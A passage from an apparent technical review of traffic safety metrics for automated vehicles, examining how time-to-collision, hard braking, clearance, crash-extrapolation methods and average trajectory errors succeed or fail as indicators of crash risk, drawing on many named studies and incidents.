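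However, the formula assumes that braking starts immediately. If both drivers in the table take one second to react, the first touches the obstacle at 1 m/s. The second has 20 m left, brakes at 8 m/s² and still hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s (32 km/h). TTC correctly indicated that neither driver had time to spare, but it doesn't measure how bad the collision would be.

### Impact speed and injury

*Complete Street Design informed by Multi-Agent Simulation* (2026), a study of street layouts, makes the same criticism of a generalised form of TTC and adds a severity measure based on the estimated energy of the collision. The severity measure distinguishes a conflict between a car and a pedestrian from one between two cars, even when their times to collision are similar. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so it has 400 times as much at 20 m/s as at 1 m/s.

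Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, estimated how a pedestrian's risk of injury and death depends on impact speed. They analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck a pedestrian, weighted to match national figures because their databases contained too many severe cases. The risk of serious injury reached 10% at 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h, and the risk of death reached 50% at 68 km/h. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) gives the risks at 20 mph (32 km/h), the impact speed of the late-braking driver above, as 18% for serious injury and 1% for death. At 35 mph (56 km/h), they are 67% and 19%.

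Vehicle shape also matters, though less at low speed. As speed increases from 24 to 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury rises from 9% to 52% for a car of median height, and from 11% to 91% for a median pickup truck.

These curves do not cover the bump at 1 m/s, because Monfort and Mueller left out impacts below 5 km/h, as well as pedestrians under 16. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* helps fill both gaps with tests in which small vehicles hit a 15 kg child dummy in the chest. At 1.0 and 1.5 m/s there was no significant risk of serious injury. At 3.1 m/s, the estimated risk was 32% for a 60 kg service robot and 51% for a 133 kg personal mobility device. A car is far heavier and can run over a child who falls, so a slow impact with a car could still be harmful.

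### What the filters remove

Because TTC is unreliable at low speed, researchers often exclude the slowest encounters. For example, Malazizi and colleagues require a closing speed of at least 0.15 m/s on freeways (Section 2). Their highest TTC limit is 1.5 seconds, so an excluded pair could have counted as risky only if the gap was below 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.23 m. On a freeway, a gap that small is almost always a tracking error, so the filter discards almost no real conflicts. In a car park, the same filter would exclude a car creeping towards a pedestrian just in front of it.

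The filter's minimum closing speed is also too low for noisy data, since the typical error of 0.64 m/s is four times as large. Setting the minimum at twice that error, as a safety margin, would raise it to about 1.3 m/s. That would exclude every encounter in which a car approaches a standing pedestrian at walking pace, even when the gap is less than 2 m and the TTC is below 1.5 seconds.

To judge risk at junctions, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, estimate when each vehicle will reach the point where the paths cross by dividing its distance from that point by its speed. They treat the encounter as risky if the two arrival times are close. When a car is moving slowly, a small change in its speed can change the result. Suppose the ego vehicle is 10 m from the crossing point and moving at 5 m/s, and another car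 is edging forward 1 m from the point. If the other car moves at 0.5 m/s, both arrive after 2 seconds and the risk looks highest. At 0.2 m/s, the other car arrives after 5 seconds and the encounter looks harmless.

Dong and colleagues therefore interpret near-stop and creeping states cautiously, to avoid exaggerating the risk. This leaves room for judgement, so two researchers could treat the same hesitant driver differently. Dong and colleagues' system also considers any vehicle within a set distance along the lane, whatever its arrival time, so it does not exclude a nearby car just because it has stopped.

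Benchmarks also need rules for a stopped ego vehicle. nuPlan does not count a collision against the planner if the ego vehicle is stationary. This is fair when another driver hits the car at a red light, but it also excuses a planner that has stopped across a cycle path. nuPlan also drops a road user from all further scoring after a collision. If a cyclist hit the stationary ego vehicle and fell, and the planner then drove over the cyclist, the second impact would not count.

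nuPlan's treatment of speed at impact has a similar gap. It calculates the intensity of each collision for display, but the score depends only on the number of collisions for which the planner is at fault and on what it hit. A planner that nudges another car at 1 m/s scores zero for the scenario, exactly like one that hits it at 20 m/s.

### Moving off beside a person

A crash similar to the cyclist example happened in San Francisco on 8 May 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), an e-scooter rider hit a stopped, empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving unit, and fell directly beside it. The robotaxi then started to move. In an earlier company account, reported by Claims Journal (2025), the robotaxi was turning at low speed when the scooter hit it, kept turning, and stopped without touching the rider again. The rider had minor injuries. Zoox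 recalled the software on 270 vehicles and improved how they track people nearby, so that they do not move when someone is close.

When a person is lying still beside a stopped vehicle, time-to-collision (TTC) is infinite. It may stay infinite when the vehicle moves off, because a straight projection of the vehicle's path can miss the person even if its rear wheels would hit them.

Acceleration does not reveal the danger either. A car that moves off at 0.5 m/s² reaches 1 m/s after travelling 1 m, and nuPlan's comfort test allows almost five times that acceleration. The consequences can still be severe. Cruise reported that one of its robotaxis pulled forward after a collision in October 2023 and dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet (6 m).

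Even an emergency stop is hard to detect at low speed. A car that brakes from 1 m/s at 5 m/s² stops in 0.2 seconds. After the speed is smoothed with a one-second moving average, the peak deceleration is at most 1 m/s², because the speed changed by only 1 m/s. A count of braking events harder than 3 m/s² would miss the stop. At junctions, deceleration can also raise false alarms, as *A Probabilistic Framework for Estimating the Risk of Pedestrian-Vehicle Conflicts at Intersections* points out, because it measures only how strongly a driver responded.

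### Clearance

Very small gaps can be measured directly as clearance, the shortest distance between the outlines of two road users. The minimum clearance is the lowest value during an encounter. Clearance needs no closing speed or prediction, so it works even for a stationary car and a person lying beside it. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (Avineri, Gil and Aperstein, 2026) used drone recordings of German junctions with a position accuracy of about 10 cm. An error of that size changes the clearance by about 10 cm at any speed, which matters little for a 1 m clearance but could hide a 10 cm one altogether.

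Many US states require drivers to leave at least 3 feet (0.9 m) of clearance when passing a cyclist, and Germany requires 1.5 m in towns. A car that passes a cyclist on a parallel path, 5 m/s faster and 0.3 m to the side, breaks both rules. Yet the TTC is infinite and the lateral acceleration is zero throughout the pass.

The difference between a 0.9 m and a 1.5 m clearance matters if the cyclist swerves. A 4.5 m car needs about 1.3 seconds to pass a 1.8 m bicycle at that speed difference. If the cyclist veers towards the car at 1 m/s just as the front bumper draws level with the back wheel, a 0.9 m clearance is gone after 0.9 seconds, while the car is still alongside. A 1.5 m clearance would last 1.5 seconds, long enough for the car to get past.

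Clearance also has a weakness, because it ignores speed. Passing a pedestrian at a distance of 1 m is unremarkable at 5 km/h but frightening at 60 km/h. A single distance limit would therefore be too strict in a car park or too lenient on a main road, unless the researcher also sets a maximum speed for each distance. The Mcity assessment by Liu and colleagues similarly uses distances alongside TTC to grade a vehicle's caution.

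### Tests with pedestrians

Del Re, Certad and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments*, tested TTC directly in slow encounters. A remotely controlled robot, standing in for an automated tram, followed a fixed track through a pedestrian area in Linz, Austria. Ten volunteers repeatedly walked across its path while answering trivia questions on a phone, on some rounds also listening to music through headphones. When someone stepped into a zone in front of the robot, a warning came from the robot, the phone app or both, or was randomly withheld.

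Of 224 encounters, 184 were usable. In 164 of these, the volunteer crossed in front of the robot, and in the other 20, the volunteer stopped to let it pass. Del Re and colleagues computed TTC only for those 20, dividing the volunteer's sideways distance to the robot's path by their walking speed towards it. Three of the 20 had no collision course and so no TTC. The remaining 17 were too few for a statistical test, so the researchers could not use TTC to test whether the warnings made people safer.

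In the crossing encounters, which were more informative, the average post-encroachment time was 2.97 seconds without a warning and 3.41 seconds with one, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). The improvement was clearer for volunteers wearing headphones (p = 0.01). The study had ten volunteers and used a robot much smaller than a tram, so it provides little evidence about real trams. The researchers also dropped three encounters in which pedestrians or other obstacles forced the robot to stop, and those may have been among the closest.

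The result also shows that a fixed time limit would often flag ordinary behaviour around slow vehicles. The Pennsylvania transport department treated every post-encroachment time below 3 seconds as critical. By that standard, roughly half of the unwarned crossings in Linz were critical.

For *Evaluating the reliability of automatically generated pedestrian and bicycle crash surrogates*, Sengupta, Guler and colleagues (2023) had reviewers watch up to 100 such critical events from each of 15 signalised junctions in Pennsylvania, which were filmed for a week each. The reviewers looked at how close the road users came, whether anyone took evasive action and whether both seemed aware of each other. They confirmed only 89 (6%) of the 1,470 events involving a pedestrian or cyclist as conflicts. The vehicles averaged 14.4 mph (23 km/h) at the moment of conflict, almost exactly the speed at which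 Monfort and Mueller put the risk of serious injury at 10%. The reviewers' judgements were partly subjective, but even if they missed half of the real conflicts, almost nine out of ten alarms would still have been false.

TTC limits are also biased at low speed, because a limit of 1.5 seconds corresponds to a distance of 1.5 m at 1 m/s and 5.3 m at 3.5 m/s. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) used a TTC variant and post-encroachment time to count conflicts in computer-generated encounters. Fewer than 40% of encounters were conflicts when either the vehicle or the pedestrian moved below 1 m/s, compared with over 80% when both approached 3.0–3.5 m/s. Higher speeds do leave less time to react, but using a limit in seconds probably explains part of this difference, since more encounters would fall below it at higher speeds even if people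 kept the same distances.

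## Whether short times and hard braking foretell crashes

A TTC limit or a count of hard braking is evidence about safety only if drivers who cross the limit or brake hard more often also crash more often. Otherwise, it measures caution or comfort. The thresholds in Section 3 are based on the assumption that this link exists, and the evidence for it differs for roads, crash totals and individual moments.

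### The ladder and the objection to it

The safety pyramid from Section 1 goes back to H. W. Heinrich, an industrial safety engineer who wrote in 1941 that accidents without injury usually have the same causes as accidents with serious injuries. On this view, a near-crash differs from a crash only in having a less severe outcome. A 1980 edition of Heinrich's book acknowledged, however, that severe accidents might arise in different circumstances.

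Knipling and af Wåhlberg argue in *The Heterogeneity Principle* that the ladder does not fit traffic. In the 100-Car study, whose triggers Section 3 described, 37 of the 69 crashes (54%) involved only one vehicle, which was at fault, for example when a car ran off the road. The same was true of only 59 of the 761 near-crashes (8%). The mix of event types in near-crashes closely resembled that in milder incidents (a correlation of 0.96) but not that in crashes (0.44). A driver who falls asleep and hits a tree usually makes no sudden manoeuvre first, and there is no second road user from whom to compute a TTC.

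The 54% should be read with care because naturalistic studies count every contact as a crash, including a tyre touching a kerb. In the later SHRP2 recordings, 64% of the 597 minor contacts were road departures, compared with 12% of the 98 most severe crashes. Rear-end crashes, for which TTC works best, made up 54% of the severe ones. But Knipling and af Wåhlberg also cite national figures in which the shares of single-vehicle crashes and of crashes involving alcohol or speeding rise sharply with severity. An American estimate put the share of drowsy drivers at 3% in crashes without injury and 15% in fatal ones.

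*Evaluating relationship between near crashes and crashes* drew a more favourable conclusion from the same 100-Car data. It found that how often a factor contributed to near-crashes was strongly related to how often it contributed to crashes. It also found that combining the two kinds of event consistently underestimates risk. For instance, if texting made near-crashes twice as likely and crashes four times as likely, a dataset with ten near-crashes for every crash would show the combined events as only slightly more than twice as likely. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) graded 2,000 SHRP2 near-crashes by severity and judged them good substitutes for moderate and high-severity events, but not yet for extreme crashes.

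Early attempts to match conflicts with crashes at particular sites gave mixed results. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, describe studies from the 1980s in which crashes rose, fell or stayed the same as conflicts increased. They explain the difficulty with a formula from the traffic researcher Ezra Hauer:

expected crashes = number of conflicts × crash-to-conflict ratio

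Swedish researchers estimated the ratio of crashes to conflicts at very roughly 1 in 100,000 for urban conflicts with a TTC below 1.5 seconds. Conflict counts predict crashes only if this ratio is stable, and Davis and colleagues show that it depends on how well drivers take evasive action. Suppose a junction has 100,000 mild conflicts a year, in which a driver must brake at 2 m/s², and 1,000 severe ones that require 7 m/s². If drivers fail to react in one of every 10,000 mild conflicts and brake too weakly in one of every 200 severe ones, the mild conflicts cause ten crashes and the severe ones five. Counting only severe conflicts would leave out the mild ones that cause two-thirds of the crashes.

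### Roads with more hard braking

The largest recent comparison of roads is *From Lagging to Leading*, by researchers at Google, Virginia Tech and other universities. They combined about 1.7 million police-reported crashes over ten years in California and Virginia with hard braking recorded through Android Auto, Google's in-car software. The data covered about 166,000 road segments. Arora and Li (2026), in *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, give the threshold for hard braking as a deceleration of 3 m/s². Eighteen times as many segments had at least one hard-braking event as had a reported crash.

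The researchers fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for crash counts that vary more than chance alone would produce, and controlled for traffic volume, road type, number of lanes and the presence of ramps. Segments with more hard braking per mile had more crashes per mile in both states, but the link was much stronger in Virginia. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the braking rate goes with 17% more crashes in Virginia (2^0.23 = 1.17) and 1.4% more in California.

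The paper gives the example of a merge between two Californian freeways that had more than 80 crashes in ten years and 70 times the average freeway rate of hard braking. The California coefficient would predict only 9% more crashes from that much extra braking. The presence of a ramp is associated with 3.5 times as many crashes in California, so most of what makes the merge dangerous can be identified from a map.

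The coefficients may understate the true link between hard braking and crashes. The braking data came from a single month, September 2025, and noise in the braking measurement pulls the coefficient towards zero. Because the braking and crash data come from different dates, the study can also detect only dangers that persist for years, such as a badly designed junction.

*Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk*, a 2026 study of New Jersey interstates, matched 8.5 million vehicle records with about 45,000 crashes from the same six months of 2024, in one-mile segments. Each additional harsh braking event was associated with about 1% more crashes. The threshold for harsh braking was only 0.2 g (1.8 m/s²), which is ordinary braking for many drivers. Busy segments also have more braking events and more crashes even if everyone drives equally well, so the result depends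 on how fully the model accounts for traffic.

The link between hard braking and crashes also depends on where drivers brake. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a study that compared hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight junctions with traffic lights. Hard braking more than 400 feet (122 m) before the stop line was strongly associated with crashes. Drivers who brake hard that far back have probably met an unexpected queue, while those who brake hard at the line may only be reacting to an amber light.

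All of these studies compare places. Arora and Li state that their results do not support conclusions about driving behaviour separately from location. A blind bend makes good and bad drivers brake, so the same data can identify the bend without showing which driver is safer.

### Estimating crashes from the tail

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating events rarer than any in the data, such as a flood higher than any on record. In traffic research, it treats a crash as an encounter whose minimum TTC reached zero. The researcher collects the encounters with a minimum TTC below some threshold c, fits a curve to them, and reads off how often the curve would reach zero. With the usual curve, the generalized Pareto distribution:

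chance that such an encounter is a crash = (1 + ξ × c ÷ σ)^(−1 ÷ ξ)

Here σ describes how widely the TTCs spread below the threshold, and ξ describes the shape of the tail. If ξ is negative, the curve ends at a shortest possible TTC. If that endpoint is above zero, the bracket is negative and the predicted chance of a crash is zero. Multiplying this chance by the number of such encounters in a year gives the predicted number of crashes per year.

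The prediction is extremely sensitive to the shape. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a σ of 0.4:

| ξ | Chance that an encounter is a crash |
|---|---|
| −0.15 | 1 in 250 |
| −0.20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| −0.25 | 1 in 66,000 |
| −0.30 | Zero |

The method also requires crashes and ordinary encounters to come from the same process. Davis and colleagues describe a 1996 attempt to apply it to gaps, TTCs and available reaction times from instrumented cars. The fitted curves gave crashes a probability of zero. If attentive drivers never let the TTC fall below one second and crashes come from the few who are not looking, the crash rate cannot be estimated from data on attentive drivers, however much is collected.

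Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) report the most recent test in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*. They simulated the morning peak hour five times at each of five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England. In one version, the simulated drivers followed a traditional set of rules with default settings, and in the other, a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries controlled them. The researchers fitted the curve to the conflicts' minimum two-dimensional TTCs and compared the predicted crashes with police records for 2021–2023.

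Simulations with rule-based drivers predicted zero crashes, or gave no valid prediction, at every junction. With learned drivers, all five predictions fell within the 95% intervals around the real crash rates when the researchers fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results. The predicted rate was 4.25 crashes a year at the junction with the most crashes, where the real rate was 2.67, and 0.49 at the junction with the fewest, where the real rate was 0.33.

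But those intervals are very wide, because the five junctions had only 17 crashes in three years. Guessing 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five. The method's average error was 0.61 crashes a year, larger than the 0.53 from guessing one crash a year at every junction. The method did succeed at ranking, putting the three junctions with the most crashes ahead of the other two, which no constant guess could do.

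The predictions were also unstable. When the researchers pooled the five simulated hours, which should have made the estimates more reliable, two of the five predictions fell outside their intervals, and one dropped from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01. At three junctions, ξ varied by more than 0.15 between simulations of the same hour, as wide as the whole range in the table above. The calculation also treats every hour of the year as a peak hour, including the middle of the night, so part of the agreement may come from errors that cancel.

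### Warning before a crash becomes unavoidable

A measure that identifies dangerous roads can still be useless as a warning in a particular car. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this at the University of Michigan in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*. They simulated 5,050 trips of 400 m on a straight three-lane motorway, 50 of which ended in a crash. Because the simulation recorded how every other vehicle moved, they could work backwards from each crash to find when it became unavoidable, meaning that no combination of braking and steering within the tyres' grip could still have saved the ego vehicle. A good measure should raise an alarm by that moment.

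Yan and colleagues compared one-lane TTC with two newer measures. The PEGASUS Criticality Metric, from a German research project, calculates how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake or steer if the other vehicles kept their speed and heading. MPrISM, from NHTSA, assumes that one nearby vehicle does the worst thing it can while the ego vehicle responds as well as possible. They tried TTC alarm limits from 0.1 to 4 seconds and plotted the share of dangerous moments detected against the share of safe moments that set off an alarm.

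MPrISM did best in this comparison and TTC did worst. TTC missed a cut-in for the reason given in Section 6, and it cannot detect vehicles approaching from behind. All three measures failed when two cars moved into the same lane from opposite sides. But MPrISM also raised more false alarms, including during ordinary overtaking. When the alarm had to come half a second or a second earlier, each measure caught a smaller share of dangerous moments.

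The test counted every alarm on a trip without a crash as false, even if the ego vehicle had escaped only by braking hard. The search for an escape did not require the car to stay on the road, so some crashes probably became unavoidable earlier than calculated. As Yan, Feng and colleagues note in *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, the test also assumed perfect knowledge of where other vehicles were, which favours all three measures. NHTSA, which developed MPrISM, also funded the work.

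For vehicles in one lane, where TTC should be at its best, Lu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data*, compared six measures on real events. The researchers, from Tongji University in Shanghai and Delft University of Technology, took 84 near-crashes and one crash from the 100-Car study. They sorted them by how the driver braked, which gave 28 high-risk events and 57 milder ones. They then set the limit for each measure so that it caught all 28. Four of the six are:

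| Measure | Milder events also flagged | Average time from first alarm to end of event | Change in score when speeds are noisy | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 50 of 57 | 5.2 s | 0.019 | 0.23 ms |
| Required deceleration | 52 of 57 | 8.8 s | 0.016 | 0.60 ms |
| Safe-distance measure | 54 of 57 | 14.6 s | 0.006 | 297 ms |
| Probabilistic risk field | 50 of 57 | 6.7 s | 0.004 | 3,226 ms |

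The safe-distance measure assumes the vehicle ahead may brake as hard as possible, and the risk field estimates the probability of a collision from the range of accelerations that vehicle might make. Time-to-collision was the fastest to compute and tied for the fewest false alarms, but it gave the shortest warning and was most affected by errors in measured speed.

The warning times are less informative than they look, because for near-crashes they were measured to the end of the recording, and a measure that always raised an alarm would have scored best. TTC's sensitivity to noise was also small in absolute terms, partly because its limit had to be so high. Catching all 28 events took a limit of 4.5 seconds, which is three times the usual one and flags nearly everything. The limit had to be that high because in one high-risk event the two cars were travelling fast at almost the same speed.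 The Delft team's later test on SHRP2 events (Section 6) had far more data and found that TTC's main weakness was outside the lane.

### Braking as a warning and as an escape

Lu and colleagues used hard braking to define high risk, but it can also be a good response to someone else's mistake (Section 1). McClafferty and Walker (2024) add in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* that drivers often take stronger evasive action than the situation requires. Some of the 28 high-risk events may therefore have been ordinary events in which startled drivers overreacted.

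In 2022, the developers of a rival measure argued that recorded acceleration does not track hazard. They pointed out that an accelerometer does not detect other road users and that drivers have steered smoothly into collisions. A skilled driver who brakes for a child chasing a ball into the road also produces the same reading as a careless driver. Their measure combines the distance and relative speed between road users, the grip of the road, and each road user's ability to stop or turn. They had an interest in the comparison, and they had not yet published a check of their measure against crash records when they introduced it.

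In the road studies, braking rates and crash rates rise together in California, Virginia and New Jersey, which contradicts the strong version of this argument but not the version about individual vehicles. Thousands of drivers of every ability pass the same hazards on a road segment, so differences in skill largely average out and the braking rate reflects the hazards. A researcher comparing two vehicles is trying to measure the difference in skill.

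Suppose two automated vehicles each meet 100 sudden hazards. Vehicle A brakes hard every time and never crashes. Vehicle B brakes hard for 80 hazards but fails to detect the other 20 and crashes each time. Because B brakes hard 20% less often, a count of hard braking would rank it as the safer vehicle. The count is a fair comparison only if both vehicles meet the same hazards and detect them, and a researcher who could establish that would have little need for the count.

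Acceleration is more useful when considered with the situation that caused it. If a vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² when the required deceleration is 2 m/s², it has overreacted. If the required deceleration is 5.5 m/s², the researcher can look back a few seconds to see whether another driver cut in or the vehicle had been following too closely. In McClafferty and Walker's similar rating method, trained viewers judge each near-crash from video together with its TTC, relative speed and type of conflict.

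### Whether the link holds for automated vehicles

All the real crashes in the studies above involved human drivers. *To Err Is Human* (2021) asks whether TTC and time headway, which proved useful as signs of risk for human drivers, also indicate risk for automated vehicles. In Hauer's formula, an automated vehicle can change the number of conflicts, the crash-to-conflict ratio or both, but TTC measures only the number of conflicts.

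A faster reaction lowers the ratio because, as Section 3 showed, the vehicle can still avoid a collision at a TTC too short for a person. Such a vehicle could have twice as many encounters below 1.5 seconds as a human driver and still crash less. Software that fails to recognise a pedestrian raises the ratio, because it will not brake for that pedestrian at any TTC.

The Leeds simulations give an example of a changed ratio. The learned drivers had TTCs very similar to those of people at other junctions with traffic lights, and their conflicts predicted human crash rates reasonably well. Liu and colleagues separately counted the learned drivers' own crashes in the simulation. There were none at three junctions, but at the junction with the most real crashes there were 27 in five simulated hours, or 47,304 a year. Extreme value theory had predicted 4.25 a year there from the same drivers' conflicts,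 which was roughly right for people in Leeds but about 11,000 times too low for the learned drivers.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained many conflicts but hardly any crashes, so the model learned how people avoid crashes but not how they end up in them. The same could happen with an automated vehicle that learns to drive from recordings of human driving. Its near misses would resemble those of human drivers, but its crashes would have different causes, such as a fault that occurs only in one unusual arrangement of vehicles.

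Automated vehicles also crash in different ways from human drivers. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) reports that, in Californian records, another vehicle had hit the automated vehicle from behind in 73% of the crashes that happened in autonomous mode. The TTC to the vehicle ahead gives no information about those crashes. A count of hard braking could also be misleading for a vehicle with a fixed braking style. Autoware.Universe braked gently in the Mcity cut-in tests and would probably have produced few events above Google's 3 m/s² threshold there, yet it hit most of the pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

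Researchers could answer the question directly by repeating the road studies with automated vehicles, checking whether the districts or software releases with more conflicts per mile also have more crashes per mile. Waymo's fleet had about 183 injury crashes by June 2026, which is enough for a coarse first attempt. Dividing those crashes among ten districts would leave about 18 in each, and chance alone would make the count in a typical district vary by about a quarter.

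## What a small average error does and does not show

A driving model can have a small average error relative to recorded drivers and still be dangerous, although researchers often treat a small error as a sign of safety. Suppose people approach slower vehicles 1,000 times, with a minimum TTC of 3 seconds each time. Model P matches them exactly in 999 approaches and crashes in the other, which counts as a minimum TTC of zero. Its mean absolute error is 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.003 seconds. Model Q always keeps a minimum TTC of 3.3 seconds and never crashes, but its error is 0.3 seconds, a hundred times larger. Even the root mean square error is smaller for P, at 0.09 seconds against 0.3 for Q.

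P's very small average error shows that it usually drives like the people in the recordings. But its safety depends on how it handles rare encounters, which barely affect the average.

### Models that look alike on average

An average can also hide which of several models is better. Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues (2026), in *How do human factors affect the explanatory power of driver models?*, compared five versions of the intelligent driver model (IDM), a formula for how a driver follows another car:

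acceleration = a × [1 − (speed ÷ desired speed)^δ − (desired gap ÷ actual gap)²]

desired gap = s₀ + speed × T + speed × closing speed ÷ (2√(ab))

Here a is the maximum acceleration, b is comfortable braking, s₀ is the gap when standing still, T is the preferred time headway, and δ sets how quickly acceleration fades near the desired speed. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m behind a leader and closing at 5 m/s. With a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s², s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 seconds, δ = 4 and a desired speed of 30 m/s, its desired gap is 67 m and it brakes at 2 m/s². The other four versions, including the researchers' own M-IDM, combine the same terms differently.

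The researchers used 109 recordings of one car following another, 35 from a repaired part of NGSIM, 40 from highD and 34 from a Japanese dataset. They kept only recordings of at least 30 seconds in which neither the driver nor any of the three vehicles ahead changed lanes. For each recording, each model followed the real leader, and an algorithm searched for the settings that brought the model's spacing and speed closest to the real driver's. The error was the sum of the normalised root mean square errors in spacing and speed.

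When the researchers plotted all the errors for each model, the five models looked very similar. A small example with invented errors shows how this can happen:

| Recording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of model A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Error of model B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Both models have errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4, but in a different order across the four recordings. Their average errors and error distributions are therefore identical, even though A is closer to the human driver in three of the four recordings.

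Punzo and colleagues therefore compared the models one recording at a time, and counted how often each had the smallest or largest error of the five:

| Model | Smallest error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| M-IDM | 57 | 3 |
| I-IDM+ | 21 | 7 |
| IDM+ | 18 | 16 |
| I-IDM | 3 | 39 |
| IDM | 10 | 44 |

The M-IDM won more than half of the comparisons and did best in all three datasets.

However, counting wins ignores their size. In the example, A's single loss is by 3, while each of its wins is by 1. The second measure adds up the margins, after scaling them so that recordings that are hard for every model do not dominate the total. On the highD recordings, the M-IDM had the smallest error 20 times and the IDM+ only five times, yet their scores on the second measure were almost equal, at 88.9 and 87.5, because the IDM+ won by large margins.

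Each model's settings were fitted to the same recording used to test it, because the recordings were too short to split. The M-IDM has one more setting than three of the other models, which gives it a slight advantage in this kind of test. However, the I-IDM+ has the same extra setting and performed best far less often.

The result also doesn't cover cut-ins, because lane changes were excluded. The errors are in spacing and speed, and a small error in speed can mean a large error in TTC when the closing speed is low.

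### A closer fit with far more crashes

In the same study, Punzo and colleagues built 800 variants of the five formulas by adding human traits in every combination. The traits were perceiving speeds and gaps late or wrongly, anticipating what would happen next, watching up to three vehicles ahead, and adapting following distance to how demanding the situation was. Adding all four to the M-IDM reduced its error in reproducing ordinary driving by up to 81%.

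The researchers then simulated the variants behind recorded lead cars, with settings drawn from a distribution fitted to the real drivers. Most variants hit the car ahead at least once every 1,000 km, about 10,000 times the rate of rear-end crashes on Italian motorways. Many plain car-following formulas, by contrast, cannot produce a crash at all. A model can therefore have a low error in ordinary following and still produce far too many crashes or none.

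For example, having simulated drivers watch several vehicles ahead reduced the M-IDM's error by 20%, but variants with this trait crashed roughly ten times as often as those without it. The researchers suggest that the cause is how the formula averages gaps. If the first car in a line pulls away, the average gap grows, and the simulated driver acts as if the car directly ahead were farther away than it is.

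The settings that most affected accuracy, especially constant errors in perceived speed and spacing, were also those most strongly linked to crashes. Punzo and colleagues conclude that making the models fit ordinary driving better makes them less realistic in dangerous moments, and vice versa. The overlap makes this trade-off likely but doesn't prove it, because one value of a setting could suit both goals. Testing this would require tuning the models for both at once, which the researchers leave to future work. The recordings also contain essentially no crashes, so they provided little data on dangerous moments for tuning the models.

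### Behaviour that a low error can miss

Researchers can also check whether a model reproduces particular habits of human drivers. In *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) did this with three models that predict a vehicle's path for the next five seconds from the previous three seconds, all trained on NGSIM motorway recordings. CSP-LSTM is a neural network that also takes surrounding vehicles into account. IPBT weighs possible destinations and paths and checks them for collisions. BIP-KM infers where the driver is heading but ignores all other vehicles.

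The root mean square error in position ranked CSP-LSTM first:

| Model | Error after 1 s | Error after 3 s | Error after 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP-LSTM | 0.57 m | 2.10 m | 4.49 m |
| IPBT | 1.16 m | 2.98 m | 5.62 m |
| BIP-KM | 0.59 m | 2.81 m | 6.21 m |

The researchers then looked for three patterns. One was that when a car joins a motorway, the driver who would reach the merging point clearly earlier goes first. All three models reproduced this almost perfectly. One of them, BIP-KM, takes no account of the other driver, so a model can get this result right without doing so.

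The next pattern was courtesy, where a driver already on the motorway moves over to make room for a joining car. CSP-LSTM, which had the smallest error, predicted the fewest such lane changes on both motorways. Most drivers stay in their lane most of the time, so a model that almost never predicts a lane change is rarely far wrong. On one motorway, human drivers changed lanes significantly more often when the two cars were due at the merging point within a second of each other, and none of the models reproduced this difference. The evidence for this human pattern is weak, though, because it was significant in only one of ten tests (five time windows on two motorways), with p = 0.037. If the ten tests were independent, at least one result this strong would turn up by chance about 30% of the time.

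In the last pattern, drivers change to a faster lane more often when the TTC to the car ahead is short. This was visible on the less congested motorway, where CSP-LSTM and BIP-KM reproduced it fairly well and IPBT did not. BIP-KM did worst on the more congested motorway.

The models also came within 0.3 m of other vehicles more often than the human drivers generally did. This comparison is only partly reliable because the surrounding vehicles replayed their recorded paths and could not make room for the models, and position errors in NGSIM can be much larger than 0.3 m.

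Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that asking how low an average error must be is the wrong question, because the average isn't enough to tell which behaviour a model has learned. Position error is still the usual measure for path prediction, according to *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026).

In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), people judged whether each planned path in 151 unusual scenes created an additional threat. Larger position errors went with more threats for any one planner, but the link was weaker across different planners. A path 1 m to the left of the human driver's may bring the car closer to a cyclist or give the cyclist more room, and the error is 1 m either way. A developer can therefore use large errors to choose which scenes to inspect, but should not use position error to rank planners by safety.

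### Forecasting a drive without driving well

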